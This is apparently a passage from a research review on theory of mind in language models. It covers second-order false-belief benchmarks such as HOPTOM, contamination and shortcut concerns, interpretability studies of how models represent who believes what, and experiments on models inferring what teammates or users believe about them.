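These results are encouraging, but "shortcut-free" has a limited meaning here because a rule that beat guessing by 15 points would have passed the audit. Zhong and colleagues accept that they may have missed some shortcuts. Nobody has reported the effective order of OpenToM's questions. If many of its second-order answers match a first-order answer, practice on first-order questions would raise second-order scores without any nested reasoning. This is worth checking because, in Zhong and colleagues' error analysis,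 about half of the trained model's genuine mistakes came from losing track of the right character or object, which included treating second-order questions as first-order ones.

### Scores on questions that need two events

For HOPTOM, You and colleagues decided who sees each event, and who knows they saw it, before writing any story. They made ten such designs, each with ten versions that use different names, settings and objects. Each version is written as both a narrative and a dialogue. Every story has one question at each order from one to five, all with full effective order, and four control questions. Most of the control questions have a lower effective order, and the rest have full effective order but share their answers with simpler questions. Models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

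The table gives the percentage of full-order questions that each of four models answered correctly. Scores for immediate answers cover narratives and dialogues, while scores for written reasoning cover only narratives.

| | First-order, immediate answer | Second-order, immediate answer | First-order, written reasoning | Second-order, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 94 | 58 |
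| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 93 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 98 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 76 | 68 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 90.3 | 62.0 |

When the models answer immediately, their average score falls by 29 points from first to second order. Long or confusing stories can't fully explain the drop, because each story has a question at both orders. When the models write out their reasoning, the average rises at both orders, but a gap of 28 points remains. Only GPT-6 Sol scores slightly lower at second order when it writes out its reasoning, and the different mix of stories could explain a change that small.

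The scores do not fall steadily as the order rises. When answering immediately, the models averaged 43.6 per cent at third order, almost the same as at second, and Claude and Gemini did better at third. The exact size of the drop at second order is uncertain, because each of the ten designs supplies a tenth of the questions at every order, and one unusually hard design could lower an average by several points.

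The second-order figures probably also understate the models' best performance. You and colleagues did not request extended thinking in their main tests. This built-in mode lets a model reason at length before answering. When they turned it on for fourth- and fifth-order questions, average accuracy rose to about 60 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for immediate answers. They report no second-order scores in this mode, but a model that gets 60 per cent of fourth-order questions right should do at least as well at second order, unless the second-order questions are unusually awkward.

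Answer format also affects scores. When You and colleagues offered seven options for each narrative question, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on full-order questions across all five orders rose from 35 to 89 per cent. Gemini gained 11 points, while GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek barely changed. The options may have helped Claude eliminate wrong answers, although they can include the object's real location and the answers to simpler questions, so a model that ignored the outer characters would often have found its wrong answer among them. Alternatively, Claude may have been able to work out many of the answers but not done so when it had to produce them unaided. Until an experiment distinguishes these explanations, Claude's 33 per cent at second order is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

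HOPTOM scores may also be too high, because a question with full effective order can still have the same answer as an easier question, as in the cake story without the peek. You and colleagues examined this in two models with publicly available weights, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. On full-order questions at second order and above, Gemma got 64 per cent right and Qwen3 got 56 per cent when a simpler belief or the object's real location gave the same answer. When neither did, each model got about 10 per cent right. Most of their mistakes on second-order questions were to report the inner character's own belief. The paper does not give this breakdown for the four leading models, so some of their correct answers may also be coincidences.

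The human results are too limited to show how hard the questions are. Twenty people recruited through a Chinese online survey panel read three of the stories and answered 27 questions. They got 58 per cent right at first order and 32 per cent at second order, but 77 per cent on the second-order controls. The gap between the two second-order scores supports the idea that easier routes inflate scores. However, participants could not reread a story while answering, whereas a model has the full text throughout. Adults scored 96 per cent on Street and colleagues' first-order statements, so a first-order score of 58 per cent suggests that many participants had forgotten details. The pilot therefore gives no reason to think that models have overtaken people at this kind of reasoning.

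### A perfect score on shorter items

Other recent results seem to contradict the HOPTOM scores. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used items only a few words long in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. A typical item states that Ben thinks the cup is blue and that Anna knows it is actually red. The model must then complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The right answer is blue, and the frontier models they tested each scored 100 per cent on 60 items.

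The items block two common shortcuts. Each item mentions two colours, so a model cannot succeed by copying the only colour in the text. The order of the statements is random, so repeating the last colour works only half the time. To check the design, Steele and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model. It scored 94 per cent when the text contained one colour and 28 per cent when it contained two, because in the second case it tended to give the cup's true colour.

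In a second type of story, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another character moves it. The model has to say where the second character thinks the first believes it is. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 94 and 97 per cent on the two types. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, scored 88 per cent on the cups but only 57 to 65 per cent on the moved objects, a weakness that the cup stories alone would not have revealed. Its answers about the moved objects depended heavily on the order in which the text mentioned the two places.

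These controls do not rule out one shortcut, which is to ignore Anna and answer with what Ben himself thinks, that the cup is blue. Steele and colleagues did not test their scores for this shortcut, and the analysis here is this report's own, based on the items they describe. The story about the moved object has the same weakness, because it is the cake story without the peek, and the first character still believes the object is where he left it. The cup item also leaves out whether Anna knows what Ben thinks, so "blue" is correct only if the reader assumes that she does.

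This largely removes the contradiction. On HOPTOM, the most common second-order mistake Gemma and Qwen3 made was to report the inner character's own belief, which would get a perfect score on Steele and colleagues' items. The perfect scores show that frontier models can keep a character's false belief separate from reality even when the question is nested, but not that the models take the outer character into account.

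A small addition would fix the items. If someone secretly told Ben that the cup was green, he would think it was green while Anna still thought he believed it was blue. Steele and colleagues wrote an item with three values that separates the two beliefs in this way, but only one model, Qwen2.5-14B without instruction tuning, handled it well enough to be useful. They used the item to study that model's internal workings.

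Their results also show why a low score can mislead. Before instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 9 per cent on the cup items because it usually gave the true colour. When the prompt led it through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of that belief, it scored almost 100 per cent. It could evidently carry out the steps but did not do this without guidance.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

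Contamination is hard to detect from scores alone. Strachan and others (2024) gave GPT-4 a large collection of published theory-of-mind tests and found that it matched people on false-belief tasks. Keller and Eisenmann report that critics objected that GPT-4's training data probably included those tests. Researchers have responded by writing new items, altering existing ones and testing models that are easier to inspect. The best-known examples of each approach tested only first-order belief.

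A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks for Kosinski. A model that had never seen these tasks could not have recalled them word for word, but familiar plots could still have helped it, because a new story about a mislabelled bag or a moved cat has the same outline as many published ones.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made four changes to each of two Kosinski tasks that GPT-3.5 had passed. In the first task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Each change should stop a reader from giving the original answer. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 still assigned to that answer.

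| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes it | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | original container | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of inside them | original container | 97% |
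| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | original container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | original container | 99% |

Kosinski's tasks were new, so these errors are unlikely to come from recalling a leaked answer. They look more like the result of a learned pattern in which a character in this kind of story always expects to find the thing that is not there. Ullman suggests that repeated exposure to such stories in training could produce this pattern. A model can still rely on it when the wording is new, but changing the plot can reveal it.

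A model can also fail an altered story for other reasons. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) found that many failures on the transparent bag came from missing knowledge about transparent containers. That explanation does not fit the phone call or the question about Mark, neither of which requires knowing how transparent things look. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to irrelevant details. Ullman reported in an earlier version of his paper that the model gave the wrong answer to a further prompt about which food Sam loves. He later traced this to an accidental double space in the story, and with a single space the model favoured the right answer.

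*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports Kosinski's reply that Ullman picked only two of the 40 tasks and built eight true-belief scenarios from them. The objection would be reasonable if Ullman were estimating how often a model fails, since eight hand-picked cases cannot provide a rate, but he was asking whether the model had learned a general skill. He compares it to a machine that answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. The machine would average over 99 per cent, but the failure shows that it has not learned to multiply. His argument is convincing for GPT-3.5, but we can learn little from it about the much stronger models available now. The nearest equivalent for second-order stories is van Duijn and colleagues' 2023 finding that large models did not always pass reworded versions of a test they could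 pass in its original form.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models with public weights on 192 short passages, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. In half of the versions the character sees the object move, and in the other half she does not, so the correct answer changes while most of the text stays the same. The study also varied which location the passage mentions first and which it mentions last. A model that always chose the original location, the first one mentioned or the last one mentioned would get only half of the answers right.

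Under these conditions, the 41 models averaged 56 per cent. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for 613 people who each read one passage. Larger models generally did better. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the sample did not include the leading closed models, so the results do not show how well current frontier systems would do.

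Trott and colleagues argue that contamination is almost impossible to detect in closed models and easier to investigate in open ones. But checking what text a model was trained on requires the training data as well as public weights, and that data is available for only some of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues do not report searching it for their passages, although researchers have run such a search for a container game discussed later in connection with self-knowledge. The passages were new when the team first used them in 2023, but most of the models are more recent. Some of them could therefore have been trained on the passages, though any such exposure evidently did not help them much.

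For second-order belief, HOPTOM currently offers the best protection against leaked items. You et al. tested the closed models in September 2026 and published the benchmark in October, so those models are very unlikely to have seen its stories. They could still have learned general patterns from older tests. In HOPTOM's full-order questions, the event that settles the innermost belief also always comes before the events that settle the outer ones. You et al. suspect that some models occasionally got the deepest questions right just by naming an early location. Once the stories circulate online, later models could learn both the answers and this ordering, so future tests will need new stories with the events in a different order.

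## What happens inside a model that tracks a nested belief?

A model that ignores the outer character, Amy, and reports Ben's own belief may still answer correctly, so a right answer often doesn't show whether the model took Amy into account. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also study the computation behind the answer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has activations that carry information about that token and the text before it. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model predicts the next word from the activations at the last token.

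### Reading a belief from activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a model's activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used probes to look for beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one of the paper's stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded the activations of each attention head at the last token. They trained some probes to predict whether the statement was true and others whether the main character believed it.

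Probes trained on single attention heads predicted the truth with up to 98 per cent accuracy. They predicted the character's belief with at most 78 per cent accuracy, and on most heads they did no better than guessing, which would score 50 per cent.

The 78 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Whether Noor believes the statement depends on which milk it names and whether she saw the swap. These probes only take a weighted sum of activations, so if the model stored the two facts separately, a probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 per cent. Zhu and colleagues' ten best heads all beat that baseline, but by only 1.5 to 3.3 points, so the model seems, by a small margin, to combine the two facts into something like "Noor believes this".

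A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, Zhu and colleagues steered the model by pushing the activations of its most informative heads in a chosen direction while it answered questions. The most effective direction was the one their probes associated with false statements that the character believes. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers to two-option questions about the character's belief.

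| | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Mistral improved substantially, while a push in a random direction barely changed its scores. DeepSeek mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, and a random push gave it a higher score (40 per cent) on both versions together. The evidence that these directions help a model reason about beliefs therefore comes mainly from Mistral.

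The "self" in the title's phrase "self and others" is an all-seeing reader of the story, which Zhu and colleagues call the oracle or the "God's-eye view". A probe for the oracle's belief predicts whether a statement is true in the story. The researchers treat this as the model's own belief because the model has read the whole story, but any attentive reader would believe the same thing. That belief doesn't include what this particular model knows from training, how confident it is or what it would do. So the result is not evidence that a model knows its own states, despite how the title sounds, and Zhu and colleagues warn against reading the study as evidence of self-awareness.

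### How a model looks up who believes what

An interchange intervention tests what activations do by copying some of them from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and, when asked what she thinks, answers "blue". A researcher runs the model again with "red" in place of "blue" in the text, then copies part of the second run's activations into the same place in the first run and changes nothing else. If the answer changes to "red", the copied part carries information about the colour.

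In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used this method to trace a whole computation, mainly in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and it appears to answer in four steps.

1. It marks Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first of their kind in the story, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second.
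2. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", and the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee".
3. When the question arrives, it copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the last token. Attention heads look back for the drink with matching marks and retrieve that drink's own mark, "second drink".
4. Attention heads use "second drink" to look back again, and this time they fetch the word "coffee".

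Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. It suits a model that processes a story before the question appears, because the model can leave each fact labeled and in place, and retrieve it only if a question requires it.

The best evidence for these steps comes from an experiment with a second story, in which Carla and her cup come first and the cup contains tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the tea run into the coffee run. When they copied from any layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", so by then it had already retrieved the word. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", although nobody in either story believes that Carla's cup contains beer. This is the answer to expect if the copied activations mean "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story.

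Another lookback handles what characters can see. If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla, the right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The model forms a mark at the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses a copy of that mark at the question's tokens to look back to the sentence. Between layers 24 and 31, copying activations at only the sentence or only the question did not change the answer, but copying them at both did, as expected if the two copies of the mark have to match. The model probably retrieves Carla's own mark, though Prakash and colleagues could not confirm this with only two characters.

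In the stories about drinks, a character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, so the model mostly has to remember who filled what. The researchers also report that the mechanism extends to stories like Noor's, in which a character can be wrong. But all the questions they describe are first-order. To answer a second-order question, the model would also have to use information about who can see whom to work out what Carla thinks Bob has seen.

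### Separating the content from the point of view

Steele and colleagues, who found that frontier models answered their short second-order items perfectly, also studied how smaller open models distinguish belief from reality. In a typical text, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. They searched for a subspace, a small set of directions in the activations, that would change the model's answer when they swapped it between runs. The search adjusts the directions until the swap works as often as possible, without changing the model's weights.

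They found two parts with different jobs. The *value slot*, located at the colour word, holds the content of a belief or fact. A subspace trained to change the model's answer about Anna's belief was 87 to 95 per cent as effective, depending on the model, at changing its answer about what is true. The slot therefore holds "blue" or "red" without recording whose view it is.

The *router*, at the end of the question, selects whose view the model reports. Steele and colleagues found it by copying activations from a text about a different object with a different colour. Suppose a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. The model would normally complete "The cup is" with "red". When the researchers insert the router from a text in which someone believes a bowl is green, the answer changes to "blue" rather than "green", which indicates that the router doesn't carry a colour. This switch from reality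 to belief worked every time in all the models they tested, and so did the reverse. Belief and reality also have separate routers, and each has little effect on questions about the other.

These results also show that a probe can mislead researchers about where a model separates belief from reality. In one model, a probe at the colour word distinguished perfectly between a colour that belonged to Anna's belief and one that belonged to reality. But that information lies outside the slot, and the swaps show that the model chooses between belief and reality at the question.

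The slot works the same way when the model has to infer the belief. Suppose Anna paints a cup blue, Ben repaints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, so Carol should think the cup is blue. Changing which painter Carol sees changed the model's answer in about 99 per cent of cases. Intervening on a subspace trained on beliefs stated in the text also changed most of these inferred beliefs, at least in models without instruction tuning. Steele and colleagues conclude that a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues found determines what Carol saw and writes the result into the same slot.

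The slot and router also work for contexts other than belief. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) examined texts in which a cup has one colour in reality and another in a painting, yesterday or in a hypothetical situation. They trained a router on one kind of context and applied it to the others. On a scale where 0 means no better than a random subspace and 1 means full control, the router averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three small models from different families. Results for belief were similar to those for the other contexts. So, at least in simple cases, a model seems to separate what Anna believes from what is true in much the same way as it separates what a painting shows from what is true.

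### What changes when the belief is nested

In an appendix, Steele and colleagues test whether nested beliefs have their own slot in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they describe the results as preliminary. A subspace trained on first-order questions was 0.90 times as effective at changing answers to second-order questions as it was at changing answers to first-order ones. A subspace trained on second-order questions was fully effective on first-order ones, at 1.00. Both kinds of question therefore seem to use the same slot.

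This is less surprising than it sounds, because belief and reality also share a slot. A model can also pass these second-order items while ignoring Anna. It would then be answering the same question twice, so we would expect near-perfect transfer.

The router provides a better test. Steele and colleagues studied it in Qwen2.5-14B, the only model that could handle their three-colour item, with worked examples in the prompt. On this item, ignoring Anna gives the wrong answer. The router for Anna's view of Ben's belief had no measurable effect on questions about Ben's own belief, and vice versa. If the model had ignored Anna, the same router should have affected both kinds of question. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can process the outer layer of a nested belief separately, but it comes from one model and one kind of item.

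In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues found that combining other contexts, as in a painting of a photograph, also produces a new router over the same slot, in models from more than one family. This adds some indirect support, since a router for nested belief would fit the pattern, but nobody has yet shown one in a second model.

You et al. studied what goes wrong when a model loses track of the layers. They blocked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B from attending to one paragraph of a story at a time and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the whole question, such as the cake going into the fridge, made its answer at least 100,000 times less likely. Hiding the paragraphs that settle the intermediate layers of belief had much smaller effects.

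Many wrong answers were correct for a shorter version of the chain, such as what Amy herself believes. In 81 per cent of these cases for one model and 90 per cent for the other, the paragraph that settles the shorter chain had the largest effect. The models were evidently relying on evidence for the wrong person's perspective. These figures do not cover the most common second-order error, in which a model gives the inner character's own belief.

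The two models could often extract the right information when they didn't have to choose between perspectives. As on Hi-ToM, You and colleagues had a program answer from the models' records of who witnessed what. Accuracy on questions where no simpler answer is correct then rose from about 10 per cent to 58 per cent for Gemma and 31 per cent for Qwen3. Qwen3 gained less partly because its records often left out who had seen whom.

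A model could answer the cake question correctly by looking up the one event that determines the answer, so these results don't show that it works out Ben's belief first and then Amy's view of it. A single lookup would also explain why hiding the intermediate paragraphs matters so little. But the model has to identify the right event, and it could do so by representing the intermediate beliefs in a form that these experiments did not detect.

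### Could a successful intervention be misleading?

An intervention can change a model's answers without revealing how the model normally produces them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) formalize this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a network follows some algorithm, researchers look for a mapping between the algorithm's steps and the network's activations, then check that interventions on the two have matching effects. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, so a match would reveal nothing about the network.

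Steele and colleagues respond by allowing only simple, linear translations and by comparing every trained subspace with a random one. They need this comparison because even a random swap can change many answers. In one of the companion paper's tests, swapping along a single random direction produced the expected change 58 per cent of the time. Swapping along a trained subspace with four directions produced it every time, so only the difference between the two figures counts as evidence.

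They also point to results, such as the transfer from belief to reality, that a subspace fitted merely to change answers would be unlikely to produce. In their most convincing check, they removed the router's directions from an otherwise normal run and asked the model about belief or reality. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model, accuracy fell from 96 per cent to zero on questions about belief and from 100 per cent to 2 on questions about reality. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The model evidently needs those directions to answer, which a successful swap alone would not establish. Steele and colleagues do not report this check for the nested router.

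One of their other checks failed in the Qwen models. Inserting a belief router into a question that is already about belief should leave the answer unchanged, but sometimes it disrupted the answer. The researchers attribute this to the inserted activations being slightly unlike those the model normally produces. This explanation is plausible, but some of the measured effects could then come from that mismatch.

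Restricting the search to linear translations keeps it from matching anything to anything, but it assumes that models store the relevant information linearly. Zhu and colleagues found that more flexible probes read beliefs more accurately than linear ones, so some of the information may be stored nonlinearly. However, a flexible probe can also compute some of the answer itself, so its higher accuracy could come from the probe rather than from how the model stores beliefs.

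This objection applies less to the beer experiment. The experiment worked when Prakash and colleagues copied all the activations at the last token, without searching for a subspace. The lookback account also predicted an answer that the model would not have given in either run without the copying.

### Would the same parts serve the model's own beliefs?

None of these studies tests whether the components that track characters' beliefs also handle questions about the model's own beliefs. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a model's own beliefs. It inserts activations from one run into separate runs where the model describes them in words, then counts how often a given answer, such as "Paris", appears. The count measures how strongly the model holds that answer internally, but it doesn't show whether the same components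 represent beliefs the model attributes to other people.

The earlier calendar example suggests a direct test. The assistant knows the meeting is on Thursday, while Dana thinks the assistant believes it is on Tuesday. Researchers could train a router on what Anna thinks Ben believes, then insert it when the model is asked when the meeting is. If the answer changed from Thursday to Tuesday, the model would seem to treat Dana and itself as it treats characters in a story.

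This would not settle the case of the chess opening, where Dana has a view about what the assistant thinks but nobody has discussed it. In the experiments by Prakash and colleagues and by Steele and colleagues, the answer is always a word in the text that the model can look back to. The assistant's opinion of the opening appears nowhere in the conversation, so the model would have to get it from what it learned in training. These experiments do not show whether or how the model could use that information to answer a question about its own beliefs.

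## Do models track what others believe about them?

A model can correctly state what a user believes about it by reading the conversation, recalling what people usually assume about AI systems, or consulting its own state. Two comparisons would help distinguish these methods. Researchers could give the same conversation to a different model and ask it the same question about "the assistant". If that model does equally well, the visible text is enough to answer the question. They could also ask about a user whose belief differs from the usual assumptions, so that relying on those assumptions gives the wrong answer.

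Who "you" refers to in the question also matters. In most experiments so far, the model plays someone whose situation or opinions the researchers invented. Few studies concern what an assistant itself knows or can do.

### Players in a game

Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, questioned language models about their teammates during a cooperative game. Three copies of a model, called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, had to defuse five bombs in five connected rooms by applying coloured tools in the right order. Each player had tools in only two of the three colours. In each round, a player could move, inspect a bomb or use a tool, and could also message both teammates. Players saw only the contents of their own room, but they also received their teammates' locations.

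When a player acted, the researchers asked about the consequences. After Alpha entered Room 5, for example, they could ask Alpha whether it knew what was in the room, whether Charlie knew, and whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew. The last question is second-order and concerns what Charlie believes about the knowledge of Alpha, the model's own player. Human annotators who could see every event and message determined the correct answers.

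The researchers tested the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models' input included only the last two rounds of the game, so the researchers also tested GPT-4 with a written record of the information it had, which it updated as it played. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with a written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the player knows | 79.0 | 80.0 | 97.2 |
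| What a teammate knows | 41.9 | 60.0 | 80.1 |
| What a teammate thinks the player knows | 11.6 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were almost equally good at saying what they knew, but their scores differed by 53 points when they had to say what a teammate thought they knew. In this game, being able to report one's own knowledge was not enough to infer what a teammate believed about it. The written record, which covered the player's own view of the game but not what the others knew, improved scores by 17 points on the player's own knowledge, 20 on a teammate's knowledge, and only 5 on what a teammate thought the player knew.

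The hardest questions involved messages that turned out to be false. In one case, Alpha, played by GPT-4, told the team it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach. The researchers then asked whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in that room. Alpha did not know, though Charlie might have assumed it did from the message until the game showed where Alpha really was. GPT-4 answered that Charlie might expect Alpha to learn the contents eventually. It had missed that it never reached the room, and this error about its own situation led to an error about Charlie's view of it.

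The scores are hard to compare with guessing because Li and colleagues do not report how often "yes" and "no" were each correct. Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. ChatGPT scored only 11.6 per cent, so it was probably making the same mistake repeatedly, such as saying "no" when the answer was usually "yes". If so, a model that always said "yes" could have beaten GPT-4. "Yes" may well have been common, because a teammate who knows which room Alpha is in can usually infer that Alpha knows what is there. The annotators also graded written answers, so some of ChatGPT's errors may have been muddled explanations.

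Stereotypes about AI would not help a model in this game, but the visible log would. The annotators used it to work out every answer without knowing anything about GPT-4 itself, so another model could do the same. Their answers also describe what a rational teammate would conclude, which may differ from what the model playing Charlie concluded. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using each player's written record as the standard instead.

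Teams of GPT-4 players defused every bomb, even though about a third of the time a player was wrong about what its teammates thought it knew. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) investigated this gap between playing well and understanding the other player. In their version of hide-and-seek, two players choose between two options at the same time. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. Some of the opponents were computer programs that estimated how likely the model was to choose each option, and the researchers could read this estimate exactly. The estimate is a first-order belief about the model, because it concerns the model's next move and not its beliefs.

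GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read the earlier rounds of 24 matches and reported what it thought the opponent's estimate was. Its reports had a mean squared error of 0.027, or a typical error of about 16 percentage points. Always answering 50 per cent gave a mean squared error of 0.013, or about 11 points. In a smaller pilot, a rule that only counted the player's past moves also had about half of GPT-5.4's error, so the visible record contained enough information for a better answer than GPT-5.4 gave. However, the opponents' estimates stayed fairly close to 50 per cent, so a model could do worse than the constant answer by moving its reports in the right direction but too far.

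GPT-5.4 could act on an opponent's belief about its player but had trouble inferring that belief. Over 54 decisions, it chose the best move 96.3 per cent of the time when the researchers supplied the opponent's true estimate, up from 66.7 per cent when it relied on its own report. Shuffled estimates led to much worse choices than true ones, so the content of the estimate mattered. Using the estimate takes little reasoning. If a seeker expects the hider to go left, the seeker will go left, so the hider should go right.

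A model can also win without an accurate estimate. Xie and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves, and it did better in both roles against the most sophisticated opponent in the training set. Its reports of opponents' beliefs were still less accurate than if it had always answered 50 per cent. This is possible in hide-and-seek because a hider makes the same choice whether it thinks the seeker has a 51 or a 99 per cent chance of going left.

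GPT-5.4 was reading records of matches already played, so the opponent was trying to predict moves that GPT-5.4 had not chosen. Knowledge of its own habits therefore could not have helped. As in the bomb game, any model could have filled the role of the "self".

### Roles in a conversation

Conversation allows for richer beliefs than "Alpha has seen Room 5", but the right answers are harder to determine. In *ToM-agent*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave one language-model agent a belief, a desire and an intention, and had it talk to another agent in conversations about emotional support or persuasion. After each exchange, the first agent made a second-order judgment about whether its partner had understood its belief, desire and intention.

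The researchers compared these judgments with those of three annotators. Precision is the share of the agent's "yes" judgments that the annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' "yes" cases that the agent identified. The table gives both as percentages for GPT-4. The paper's column headings appear to swap recall with a combined score, so the table uses the labels that fit the arithmetic.

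| | Emotional support, precision | Emotional support, recall | Persuasion, precision | Persuasion, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 56 | 26 | 38 | 38 |
| Desire | 27 | 27 | 29 | 35 |
| Intention | 50 | 59 | 26 | 30 |

GPT-4 and the annotators often disagreed. These figures do not show whether GPT-4 did better than guessing, because random guessing has a precision equal to the share of "yes" cases, which the paper does not report. The standard is also unclear. Yang and colleagues write that the annotators judged whether the first agent *believes* its partner has understood, which is a different question from whether the partner has understood.

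In the conversations behind the table, the partner predicted what the first agent would say next and revised its view of that agent when the prediction failed. With a simpler partner, GPT-4's precision and recall for intentions in the emotional-support conversations were only 27 and 26 per cent. Yang and colleagues credit the predict-and-revise method with improving second-order performance, but they added it to the partner and left the first agent, which made the judgments, unchanged. The partner may just have made its understanding more obvious. The first agent's judgments also determined when a conversation had succeeded, so GPT-4's reported success rate of 55 per cent in each kind of conversation depends on judgments that the annotators often disagreed with.

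This study partly guarded against stereotypes. Ordinary beliefs tend to coincide with common sense, so the researchers had the model generate some beliefs with the opposite meaning. But those stereotypes are about people, and the agent's "own" beliefs were in its instructions, so another model with the same instructions and dialogue could have made the same judgments.

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, gave the model some of the second-order beliefs directly. In one scene, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If the speaker does not know it is broken, the question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window will not open. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker probably wants to find out whether the window can still be opened. The model played the characters and chose what each would do from four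 options.

Across 200 scenes of this kind, Lombardi and Lenci found that GPT-4o-mini often chose actions that did not fit the characters' beliefs. GPT-5.4 made much better use of the beliefs it received in hide-and-seek, but GPT-4o-mini is older and smaller, and it also had to interpret an indirect remark before deciding what to do.

### The assistant as itself

There is little published evidence on whether deployed assistants can tell what a user thinks the assistant knows, can do or intends. The clearest example of how to test this uses a purpose-built program that is not a language model. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach the program a rule for sorting cards. The program kept one set of probabilities for what the rule might be and another for what the teacher thought it believed. It estimated the second set from the cards the teacher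 chose, allowing for teachers' common tendencies to show only cards that resemble the rule and to read the program's replies as confirming what they expected.

When the gap between the two sets grew large enough, the program gave the teacher feedback, for example that the teacher seemed to want it to learn a rule about shape but that it had not yet ruled out one about the cards' fill. The researchers analysed results from 30 people, who each taught this program and two others that did not model the teacher. After receiving two statements of feedback, people chose more informative cards when teaching this program than when teaching either of the others. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average compared with 3.14 for both alternatives. They were not significantly more confident that it understood them, and they did not finish significantly sooner.

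The study measured how well people taught, not how closely the program's estimate matched what each teacher thought. But unlike the role-playing studies, it has the program compare what the teacher thinks it knows with what it actually knows. The program can do this because it stores its own uncertainty as numbers. A language model has no such numbers to consult, so an assistant would need some other source of self-knowledge to correct a user's view of what it knows.

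*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that researchers should study how AI systems change people's behaviour when they work together, and that an AI can collaborate well without theory of mind. The card-sorting experiment supports the first point but counts slightly against the second, because people taught better when the program modelled their beliefs. However, the task was simple and the benefit was modest.

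*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question among studies of current assistants. The researchers had language models play users in 23,400 conversations with four assistants, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, and labelled each message by whether it treated the user or the assistant as having a mind. Assistants presented themselves as having a mind 10.9 percentage points more often after a user message that treated them that way. The effect of assistants' self-presentation on how users treated them was only 2.1 points.

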